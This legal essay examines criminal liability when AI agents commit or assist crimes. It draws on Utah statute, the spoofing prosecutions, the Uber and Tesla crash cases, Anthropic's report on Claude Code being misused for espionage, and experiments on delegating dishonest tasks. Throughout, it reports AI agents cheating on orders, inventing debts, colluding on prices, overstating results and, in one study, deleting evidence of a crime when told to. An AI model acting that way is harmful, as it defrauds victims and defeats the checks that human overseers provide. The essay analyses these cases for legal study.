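*Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, reprints the main passages of the judgment. The Lords assumed that informed adults of sound mind decide for themselves how to act. If one person offers the means and another makes a voluntary and informed decision to use them, the first has not caused what the second does. They quoted Williams, who wrote that urging a person to do something, or promising that it will pay, does not cause the act in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. Even physical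 help may not count as causing the act. The Lords overruled an earlier decision to convict a man of manslaughter for holding a belt tight around his friend's arm while the friend injected himself.

The usual alternative is to convict the supplier as an accomplice. This was impossible in Kennedy's case because Bosque had committed no crime by injecting himself.

The limit matters for AI agents because an operator typically gives the agent a goal, an account and some money, and the agent decides what to do with them. If its decision is a voluntary and informed act in the sense the Lords meant, the operator has not caused the crime.

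That view has some merit. An agent may have more information about the situation than its operator does, and may compare several methods before it picks one. Developers also train AI systems to refuse harmful requests, so a prompt produces a crime less reliably than a stove boils water. The causal chain can break even when nobody else is guilty, as it did in the case of Bosque's death.

But the Lords' reasons don't apply well to software. They were describing adults of sound mind, and they listed exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people who act under duress, deception or mistake. A nine-year-old also makes choices, but the law disregards them because it does not hold the child responsible. An AI agent is at most in the child's position. Bosque was also risking his own life, which an adult is largely free to do, whereas nobody thinks an AI agent has a right to decide that a pensioner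 should lose her savings.

Treating the agent's choice as breaking the chain of causation also has an absurd result. Suppose an operator tells an agent to defraud a particular pensioner and the agent does. The operator would not be the perpetrator, and could not ordinarily be an accomplice either, because there would be no guilty person to help. The operator would go free despite ordering that exact fraud, because the agent could have refused.

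A court should therefore hold that an AI agent's choice does not break the chain of causation merely because it is a choice. The operator still isn't the cause of everything that follows, because an unforeseeable event can also break the chain, such as lightning burning down a hospital. An agent asked to book a hotel may do something just as remote from the request. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, notes that some scholars keep the chain intact because humans ultimately define how an AI system works, and adds that the risks people foresaw and accepted remain crucial. In practice, then, arguments about causation will often become arguments about foresight, which the prosecution has to prove for most offences anyway.

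### Is an AI system "another person"?

Civil-law countries reach similar results through indirect perpetration. Section 25 of the German Criminal Code punishes as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence personally or "through another". Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers committing a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

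Those last words look useful for AI, which is never criminally responsible, and several scholars have treated an AI system as the innocent agent in this kind of case. Gabriel Hallevy made this one of three models of liability for AI crime. Coco disagrees because an AI system is not a person. In his view, the system is an instrument, not merely like one, and the human behind it is a direct perpetrator. German lawyers generally treat a man who sets his dog on a neighbour the same way, as committing the assault himself.

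Coco thinks the difference has little practical effect, because the ICC would treat the human as a perpetrator either way. That is right for international crimes, but the wording can matter more in national law. The Model Penal Code's rule applies to an "innocent or irresponsible person". Colorado's version, in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Behavior of another* (2018), defines an innocent person as someone who is not guilty because of duress, incapacity or unawareness. Courts interpret criminal statutes strictly, so a defence lawyer could argue that neither rule covers software. If that argument succeeded, the prosecutor would have to prove that the agent's act was the defendant's own conduct, which again raises the difficulty with offences that describe an act.

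The two traditions also differ when the intermediary is guilty. In England, a person who acts through a free and guilty intermediary is generally an accomplice. Under German doctrine and the ICC's case law, that person can still be a perpetrator if they control an organisation and commit the crime through its hierarchy. Because the test is control over the crime, applying it to AI agents would put less weight on whether the agent chooses freely and more on whether the operator could still direct or stop it.

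Coco tests the rules of international criminal law on four invented scenarios. In one, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy deploys the system and it strikes civilians, as the specialist intended. Coco compares this to pulling a trigger, provided that corrupting the data counts as an attack. Another scholar, Marco Sassòli, sees this kind of case as indirect perpetration, which means committing a crime through "another person". One reason to agree with him here is that the specialist also deceives the enemy's soldiers, who fit that phrase whether or not software does.

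In another scenario, a general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before but, under pressure for results, sends it into a city anyway, where it destroys a school. The general did not ask for this and may have hoped it would not happen, so guilt depends on the level of fault the court requires. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, and Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a perpetrator on that standard. The ICC's default rule requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have wanted a high degree of certainty about the outcome. A few known errors would probably not be enough. The two courts could therefore reach different verdicts on the same general, whichever view they took of the weapon.

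In the remaining scenarios, the software influences or informs people who then harm the victims. In one, a software engineer designs a social media algorithm to spread hatred of a minority, and mobs attack its members. The engineer can be guilty of instigation if the posts made a real difference to the attackers' decisions, but not if the attackers had already decided to attack. In another, an intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, knowing that others could misuse it, and the government uses the results for mass arrests. The officer may have aided the crime. Under the Rome Statute, a helper must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, whereas other international tribunals have accepted knowledge as enough, so here too the result may depend on the court.

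These two cases work because people carried out the attacks and the arrests. Coco argues that if an autonomous machine carries out an attack entirely on its own, the rules on aiding a crime do not apply, because there is no crime to aid. He also doubts that the rules on a commander's responsibility for subordinates would apply, since a weapon is not a subordinate who can commit crimes. He accepts that a user could be guilty by omission if they have a duty to stop an AI system, see what it is doing and deliberately let it continue.

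### Utah's provision

Utah avoids the question of whether AI is a person. Under section 76-2-107, in the Utah Code's *Culpability Generally*, a person "may be found guilty of an offense" if they commit it "with the aid of a generative artificial intelligence" or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause "a generative artificial intelligence to commit the offense". The section came from the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149*, took effect on 1 May 2024 and still has the same number.

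StateScoop reported the change under the headline *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024). The clause on aid can't have closed much of a loophole, because forging a letter on a word processor has always been forgery. The clause on prompting does more, because Utah's general rule on parties to a crime covers soliciting, commanding or helping "another person". A defendant could have argued that this excludes a chatbot, particularly in a state that denied AI legal personhood in the same year.

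Read literally, the clause on prompting is odd because an AI system cannot commit an offence. Utah law requires a guilty state of mind for everything except strict liability offences, and courts do not recognise one in software. The sensible reading is that the AI system carries out the conduct and the human supplies the fault. The section would then be a version of the innocent-agent rule that does not require the agent to be a person.

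How much fault section 76-2-107 requires depends on what "intentionally" refers to. If it refers only to prompting, it excludes hardly anyone, because people rarely prompt by accident. If it also refers to the offence, the operator must want the AI system to commit it, since Utah defines intention as a conscious objective or desire. Even if "intentionally" refers only to prompting, the operator must still have the state of mind that the offence itself requires, because another section of the Code says nobody is guilty without it and nothing in section 76-2-107 removes that protection.

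Under the narrower reading, the clause on prompting would always require a desire for the crime. That would make it harder to use than the ordinary law for Utah offences that do not specify a level of fault, because recklessness is enough for those. Prosecutors would then have little reason to rely on the clause. No reported decision seems to have settled the point.

The neighbouring section, on drones, applies if the drone was under the defendant's control at the time of the offence. The AI section has no such condition, so it can still apply when an agent commits a crime three weeks after its last instruction, while the operator is on holiday. Italy's parliament told its government to make liability depend on effective control over the system, while liability under Utah's section depends on what the person did to set the system going.

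Another limit, which may be more serious, is that section 76-2-107 borrows its definition of generative AI from a consumer-protection law that the legislature has since changed. The original definition, in Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), covered systems that interact with a person by text, audio or visual communication. The current one, in Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers only systems "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". A customer-service chatbot meets that definition, but an agent that writes code or moves money between accounts without chatting with a consumer may not. A prosecutor could reply that the underlying model was built for conversation, or could rely on the general law and treat the agent as a tool. But it is strange for a criminal provision to cover less because the legislature narrowed a duty to tell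 customers that they are talking to a machine.

Utah also has a sentencing rule similar to the Italian and Peruvian ones. Under the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 131*, a judge may treat the use of AI as an aggravating factor if the defendant used it intentionally or knowingly and it gave material assistance, meaning significant or essential help in planning, committing or hiding the crime. This definition excludes a fraudster who only has a chatbot correct the spelling, while Italy's special sentencing ranges do not settle whether they cover that case.

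### Three prompts, one fraud

Suppose a roofer in Utah needs $40,000 by Friday. He has an AI agent that can read his customer list, write emails and send invoices. By Thursday it has billed sixty former customers for repairs that nobody did, and enough of them have paid to raise the $40,000.

In one version he told it to do exactly that. He is guilty of fraud under the general law, and both clauses of section 76-2-107 also cover him. The agent may have decided which customers to bill, how much to ask for and what to say about the imaginary gutters, but that does not help him, just as the size of the dose did not help Michael.

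In another version he typed "get the money by any means". He named no crime, but "any means" includes the false bills, so he will struggle to argue that he didn't cause them. Whether he is guilty depends on what he meant. If he had $50,000 in overdue bills to collect, he may have meant only that the agent should be persistent. If nobody owed him anything and the bank had already refused a loan, there was hardly an honest way to raise the money by Friday, and a jury could infer that he wanted a dishonest one. Preferring to get the money honestly would not clear him, because under the Model Penal Code a purpose usually still counts if it depends on a condition, such as "cheat them if you have to".

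The jury may also find that he didn't care how the agent did it. If he was aware of the risk of fraud, he was reckless, which is enough for some offences but not for one that requires an intention to defraud. In a country that accepts conditional intent, a court could convict him if he accepted that risk to get the money. If he deliberately avoided finding out, a prosecutor might argue wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. His vague order is therefore much more likely to get him convicted in some legal systems than in others, and in all of them the evidence about his situation that week will probably matter more than the order's six words.

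In the last version he wrote "remind customers who still owe us money to pay". The agent found only three such customers and invented the other debts. The emails would not have been sent without him, so a prosecutor might argue that he had "otherwise caused" an AI system to commit the offence. But he didn't intend a fraud and had no reason to expect one, so he is not guilty under either clause.

This can change by Wednesday evening. If angry customers write to him and he responds by telling the agent to keep going, he has sent a new prompt and knows what it will produce. If he reads the complaints and does nothing, the prosecutor's case is weaker, because the only prompt he sent was honest. The prosecutor would have to show that leaving the agent running counts as causing the later bills, or that he had a duty to stop it. Keeping money he knows nobody owed him could be a separate offence.

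An honest operator could be guilty of a strict liability offence if the agent's act counts as the operator's. Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain of causation could therefore decide the case, whereas in a fraud trial the operator's state of mind will usually decide it first.

Utah has gone further in consumer protection than in its general criminal law. Under the Utah Code, it is no defence to a violation of the statutes enforced by the state's consumer-protection division that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act. The division must still prove everything else the particular statute requires.

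### The espionage campaign of 2025

A real case falls between the explicit order and "by any means". In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a spying operation against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

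According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and built the system that ran the agents, then stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. According to Anthropic's full report, human operators approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further into it, and the final choice of what to take. The agents worked alone between those decisions. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

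Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Even if that is accurate, the operators' small share of the work has little bearing on their guilt, just as someone who sends a bomb by a deceived messenger is still guilty. The operators wanted the break-ins, picked the victims and approved each escalation, so nobody needs to infer their intention from a vague prompt. They also lied to Claude about the purpose of the work, which puts it in the position of the deceived messenger. Even if an AI agent's choices could sometimes count as informed, the choices made in this attack would be poor examples.

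Claude's choice of steps matters little here because the operators had already chosen the crime. They did not need to know which database an agent would open, just as Michael did not need to know who would pick up the bottle. They would also struggle to claim ignorance. Claude sometimes overstated its results or reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check what it told them. The main obstacle to convicting them is that police would have to identify them and bring them to court, as with any foreign intelligence operation.

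The agents' freedom would matter more if one of them had gone beyond the list of targets. Suppose it followed a connection from a bank on the list to a small accounting firm and copied the firm's files too. Under Utah law, where an offence consists in intentionally causing a result, the prosecution can prove the intention even if the harm fell on different property from what the defendant had in mind. The operators had set the agent to break into connected systems and take what was valuable, so copying the firm's files is the same kind of harm to a different victim. The case would be much harder if the agent had used the firm's computers for something the operators had never wanted, such as running extra copies of itself. Their intention to steal the bank's data would not cover that, and a prosecutor would have to show that they had foreseen it.

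## Prosecutions over a trading program and self-driving cars

Well before AI agents came into use, American prosecutors brought cases over trading programs and self-driving cars, which act without a person approving each step. These cases show two ways to hold a person criminally liable for what such software does. A trader who commissions a program to cheat intends the crime, and the program's design helps to prove that intent. A driver who lets a car steer itself usually intends no harm, so prosecutors have to show that the driver supervised the car carelessly.

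### A program built to cancel its orders

Congress made spoofing, or placing orders while intending to cancel them, a crime in 2010. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, in the first criminal trial for spoofing.

Coscia had commissioned two trading programs from the programmer Jeremiah Park. The Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld his conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), which describes one round of copper trading in 2011. The software offered to sell five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, which made demand look strong, and the five contracts sold. To buy them back more cheaply, it placed a small order to buy at $3.2750 and offered to sell 184 contracts slightly above that price. This made supply look plentiful, the price dropped, and the small order was filled.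 The software immediately cancelled the large orders.

The round took about two-thirds of a second and would have made about $62, because a copper contract covers 25,000 pounds. Over ten weeks the programs repeated this kind of trade tens of thousands of times and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

Cancelling orders is normal, and Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of theirs. The prosecution therefore had to prove that he intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. The design of the software was good evidence of this. It cancelled a large order after a set time (usually milliseconds), once the small order was complete, or as soon as another trader filled part of the large one. The last rule is the strongest evidence, because someone who wanted to sell 184 contracts would not withdraw the offer when a buyer appeared.

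Park testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy". The trading record fitted that description. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 per cent of the large ones. The judges said that no single piece of evidence proved spoofing, but that a jury could easily infer the intention from the evidence as a whole. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence.

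Before the trial, a regulator asked Coscia why the software cancelled large orders that were about to be filled but had no similar rule for small ones. He replied, "That's just how it was programmed." This was no excuse, because he had commissioned the programming. He had specified what kind of large orders the software would place, though he did not choose any of the 450,000 individually.

### The people who wrote the code

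Park understood the software better than anyone, but he was a witness rather than a defendant. According to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), prosecutors later explained that he did not know Coscia intended to do anything wrong.

Federal prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. The Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* lists one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. Thakkar had not placed any of the orders himself, but the government argued that he knew what the software was for and agreed to help.

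Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law describe how that prosecution failed. Thakkar argued that traders could use the program legitimately, for example to place orders that are cancelled unless they fill at once. He had earned $24,000 for the work, while Sarao made more than $13 million in illegal profits with the software. The defence compared Thakkar to someone who sells a phone that a customer later uses in a drug deal. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge for lack of evidence of an agreement and called what remained a "thin case". He had also refused to let the jury treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In April 2019 the jury split ten to two in favour of acquittal, and the government decided not to try Thakkar again.

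The phone comparison is too generous to Thakkar, since he built his program to one trader's specifications. But the outcome shows that a program's design may prove little about the person who wrote it. The cancellation rules in Coscia's program were strong evidence against him because he had asked for them and knew how he would use them. A programmer may see the same rules without knowing what other orders the customer will place. The jury evidently doubted that Thakkar knew of Sarao's crime and meant to help with it.

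### Strategies that nobody wrote

A developer doesn't have to write cancellation rules for a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The developer chooses the reward and the available actions, and the system develops its strategy during training. Italy's judiciary council gave the example of an agent that began spoofing in simulations. According to *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a simulated trader trained only to maximise profit could learn to spoof as long as it could place and cancel orders.

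Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a trader that profits by moving the price. Each round of their simulation had 21 steps, and the trader had to start and finish with no shares. Under their settings, an order twenty times as large moved the price only about 1.35 times as far, so splitting a purchase into twenty parts could push the price up about fifteen times as far as buying everything at once.

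After 500 training rounds, the system had learned to buy for twenty steps and sell everything in the last one. In 1,000 test rounds, it made a small but statistically significant average profit when the price's random swings were low or moderate, and no reliable profit when they were large. The profit was a little over a third of what a simple buy-then-sell strategy earned when calculated with full knowledge of the market. A conventional method that was given the market's formula, but had to estimate the numbers in it from 500 trades, lost money on average at all three levels of price swings.

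The reward and the rules gave the system more help than the word "discover" implies. The reward formula gave it credit for buying at each step, and the rule that it finish with no holdings forced the final sale. When the researchers reversed the sign in the formula, the system learned to sell first and buy back at the end. Still, there was no mention of manipulation in the reward or the rules, and the system arrived at a pattern that a regulator would want to know about.

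A prosecutor could not call that pattern spoofing, because the trader meant every order to go through. If a system did learn to spoof, its trading record might look exactly like Coscia's, with the same tiny share of large orders filled. But no person would have asked for a decoy or a cancellation rule. The record would show how the system behaved, while the offence depends on what a human intended.

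Some evidence about the humans would remain, since they chose the reward, decided whether the system could cancel orders, and probably tested it before trading real money. If a firm's tests showed that all the profit came from a price the system had pushed up itself, and the firm started trading anyway, it would have a hard time denying that it intended the manipulation. A firm that looked only at the total profit would merely have been careless, which is not enough to prove intent.

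Mukherjee and Chang propose treating an AI system's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for human intent. That would have worked well against Coscia, whose programs pursued the goal he had given them. But when a system learns its own strategy, the connection between what it pursues and what a person wanted is what is in dispute.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Price coordination is even harder to prosecute when companies' systems settle on high prices without the companies having agreed on anything, because in the United States the crime of price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors. Prosecutors can still convict people who use software to carry out such an agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to apply the agreed prices.

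Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated trading programs that had inside knowledge of what an asset was worth. The programs earned more than they would have in a competitive market, "without agreement, communication, or intent". In some conditions, they learned to trade aggressively to punish a program that broke ranks. In noisier conditions, they stopped using aggressive strategies after a run of bad luck, which the paper calls "artificial stupidity". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that there can be no secret agreement without an agreement and no wrongdoing without intent. The objection is mostly about the word "collusion" when applied to economics, but it is close to correct as a statement of criminal law.

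AI agents built on language models do something similar when they set prices. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents instructed to care about long-term profit charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The markup over that price was 36 per cent with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which no prompt asked for coordination, but a prompt that stressed long-run profit led to much higher prices than one that pointed out that lower prices sell more.

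High prices alone do not show whether anything is keeping them high. A cartel lasts because its members punish anyone who cheats, and Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test for this punishment. They copy a running market and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. If both agents had been charging 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that punishes will cut its own price in the next period, while the same rival in the original market will still charge 1.81.

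Simple learning programs punished cheating by cutting their prices 1.3 times as much as the cheater had, which made cheating unprofitable. A small language model trained against an opponent that undercut it learned to match the cuts, but this made cheating unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. When trained against an opponent that copied its prices, the same model learned to keep them high and never punished anyone, yet it earned the same profits. Tran and Yu also prompted nine language models without training them, and one of these punished cheating. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars in their notes never started one.

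A prosecutor should therefore be careful with what an agent writes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about collusion and adds that most of the evidence comes from simulated markets and that few studies cover agents trading together in live markets. Tran and Yu's test is a better substitute for Coscia's cancellation rules because it shows what a system would do in a situation that has not yet come up.

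But knowledge does not solve the problem here, though it might with manipulation. A shop owner could try both of the prompts above and keep one because it raises prices. The owner would know exactly what the agent was doing but would still have agreed on nothing with the shop across the road.

### Careless supervision of self-driving cars

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the system failed.

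The authorities said Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone and looking down just before the crash. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports both accounts and the outcome. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, so she admitted a higher level of fault than the original charge required, but did not admit causing the death.

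The defendant in the California case was a customer, Kevin Aziz Riad. In December 2019 his Tesla, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on, left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at about 74 miles an hour and killed two people in another car. NHPR says the manslaughter case against him, which became public in 2022, was believed to be the first felony prosecution of a driver using a partly automated system. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and in 2023 received two years of probation. Tesla faced no criminal charge over the crash.

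Neither driver chose the fatal manoeuvre, but the offence didn't require them to. Both had a duty to watch the road, and legislatures have made it a crime to kill someone through sufficiently careless driving. The tool view is therefore easier to apply to these cases than to fraud or trading cases, where the offence requires intention and careless supervision usually isn't enough for criminal liability.

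### Why prosecutors did not charge Uber

Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, decided whether to charge Uber because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. In a March letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She recommended that an expert analyse the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, and returned the case to the local office.

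Any explanation is therefore partly a guess. Companies mostly become guilty through a guilty person, and nobody had charged Vasquez when Polk wrote the letter. The other obvious basis for a case was the managers' decisions, which the NTSB criticised heavily. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her or predict that she was moving into its path. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (Fortune, 2019), and had stopped putting a second employee in the car. Each decision made the test more dangerous, but a prosecutor would have needed to prove that a particular manager, or the company under some special rule, was criminally negligent in making it.

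What happened to Vasquez fits what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for what it did, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and the company behind it. Uber's engineers decided how the car would react to a pedestrian, and its managers decided that one employee would watch alone for hours. People find it hard to stay alert while a machine works well, which researchers call automation complacency. In findings quoted by Bus and Motorcoach News, the NTSB said that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk" and that this contributed to the crash.

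The prosecutor at Vasquez's sentencing answered this criticism by saying that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Someone had to watch because everyone involved knew the car was not ready to drive alone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. If the law excused Vasquez because watching is boring, it would be hard to justify putting test cars on public roads.

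I find that answer convincing about Vasquez and not about Uber.

She had a duty to watch the road, but the managers who left her to do it alone may also have been at fault, and a court can convict more than one person for the same death.

### One person, many agents

Vasquez had one car to watch and several seconds to act. A night technician might oversee forty AI agents that run the boilers in blocks of flats. If each agent asks for approval six times an hour, she gets 240 requests an hour and has fifteen seconds for each. One agent asks to switch off a carbon monoxide alarm that it has classified as faulty. Checking the alarm's history would take five minutes. She approves the request, and a tenant dies.

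It would be very hard to convict the technician, because a reasonable person in her position would probably have approved the request too. Even if she had been asleep and the system had approved it automatically, her lawyer could argue that the result would have been the same had she been awake. The better suspect is whoever decided that one technician could supervise forty agents, particularly if staff had complained that they were approving requests without reading them.

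With faster systems, nobody can approve each step. Coscia's software completed a round of trading in two-thirds of a second. A person can supervise such a system only by setting limits in advance, looking at the results and being able to stop it, so any carelessness lies mostly in how they set it up. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025), a study of negligence in German law, puts control "at the heart of liability". It also considers whether some risks are useful enough for the law to permit, in which case nobody is liable when those risks lead to harm.

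Poor supervision can therefore support a conviction only where the supervisor had a real chance to prevent the harm and the offence covers carelessness. If the technician's agents had sent tenants false bills, even very poor supervision would not be enough to convict her, because that offence does not cover carelessness.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way it drives. They are not guilty if it runs a red light, for example. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and they lose the immunity if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time.

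Each authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix problems or withdraw the authorisation. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, is a crime, and a more serious one if it leads to a death or serious injury. Driverless taxis and other services with nobody in charge inside the vehicle need a licensed operator to oversee them.

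Neither Vasquez nor Riad would have had this immunity, because both were using systems that needed a human to watch them. But the Act deals with part of Elish's criticism, because a company cannot have its car authorised as self-driving and then blame the person in the seat for not watching the road.

Under the Act, sometimes nobody will be guilty of a crime. If an authorised car kills a pedestrian and its maker has been honest with the regulator, the company may face penalties and the family may receive compensation without any criminal conviction.

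Most of this depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no court will be able to apply the immunity before then.

The same approach would be hard to apply to AI agents in general. The Act requires authorised cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but no equivalent standard exists for an agent that can write code, book travel and trade shares. The approach would be more realistic for a single task such as running boilers, where a regulator can define competent operation and list the alarms an agent must never switch off.

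## Experiments on people who delegate dishonest tasks to AI

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, so a person who gives an AI agent a profitable goal and leaves the dishonest part unsaid has an obvious defence. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that people find this arrangement tempting. In other experiments, agents cheated without any hint to do so, which makes it harder for an operator to claim that the cheating was a surprise.

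### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments based on a game that economists often use to measure cheating. Each participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

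The researchers divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to let a simple program report them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported the ten rolls | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose the number the machine would report for each face of the die | About 75% |
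| Example data | Picked one of three sets of past reports to train the machine: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were about as honest as the people who had no choice.

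The drop in honesty with explicit rules surprised the researchers. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has put the lie in writing, yet a quarter of the group wrote such rules. The researchers attribute the larger drops to vaguer instructions letting people profit without having to see themselves as liars.

The 15 per cent figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven notches counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. A later experiment suggests that people were not choosing at random. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave the same dial to 788 people, and 31 per cent of those who saw the usual labels picked the top notch, more than twice the share expected by chance. It is still hard to say what someone who picks a middle notch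 has in mind.

Engelmann and colleagues also tested whether people cheat because they don't know what the dial does. Half of the participants could preview the false numbers each notch would produce. They tried seven or eight settings on average, then chose settings just as high as participants without the preview. Changing the labels to "maximise honesty" and "maximise cheating" cut the share on the top notch from 31 to 20 per cent and raised the share on the honest notch from 11 to 30 per cent. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

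The labels suggest a weakness in both experiments. A volunteer in a paid game might reasonably think that the researchers allow any setting they offer, and only the researchers lose money when the volunteer cheats. Köbis and colleagues partly addressed this with a tax game in which cheating took money from a charity.

### Orders in plain words

Most people instruct AI agents in ordinary language, so the researchers also asked 390 people to write two sets of instructions for the die game, one for a human and one for a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines.

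In the tax game, 695 people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers. They then wrote instructions for declaring the income, which was subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85 per cent of their income and machines 83 per cent. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one participant: "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

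Human agents often refused such orders. They carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although following an instruction earned them a bonus. AI systems carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. The best way to stop the AI systems was to add a sentence forbidding false reports to the end of the user's prompt, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

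Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models, most of them newer, a far worse order. Each model monitored messages at a fictional bank, where an employee had found evidence of fraud and then written that he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the model that he had taken care of the employee "permanently" and asked it to delete the man's messages. The models did so in 105 of 160 runs. Seven deleted messages every time and four never did. One of those four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had obeyed 98 per cent of the orders to cheat fully in the die game, so a model's obedience in one task does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

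None of this makes it harder to convict the person who gave the order. The chief executive asked for the deletion, so under the tool view it is his act. But an employee who refuses can prevent the crime and later testify about it, and that check is lost when an AI agent obeys.

### What "maximise profit" would mean in court

Misreporting rolls in the die game is not a crime, because the researchers offered participants that choice. Suppose instead that an employer pays a woman $100 for each point she rolls, and that a false report is fraud. She turns the agent's dial to "maximise profit", and the agent reports ten sixes. She receives $6,000, though her rolls earned her $3,500.

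The agent's only job is to report rolls that have already happened, so it can raise her pay only by reporting them falsely. The label at the other end of the dial, "maximise accuracy", makes this fairly plain. She can say that she intended to make money, not to lie, but a jury could infer that she was practically certain the agent would report falsely, and probably that she wanted it to. She is in the same position as the roofer who told his agent to get the money "by any means" when nobody owed him any.

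If the jury thinks she was unsure what the dial did but knew it might produce false reports, she was at most reckless, which would not normally be enough for fraud in the United States. But in English law, fraud by false representation covers a person who knows that a statement might be untrue, if they are dishonest and intend to make a gain or cause a loss.

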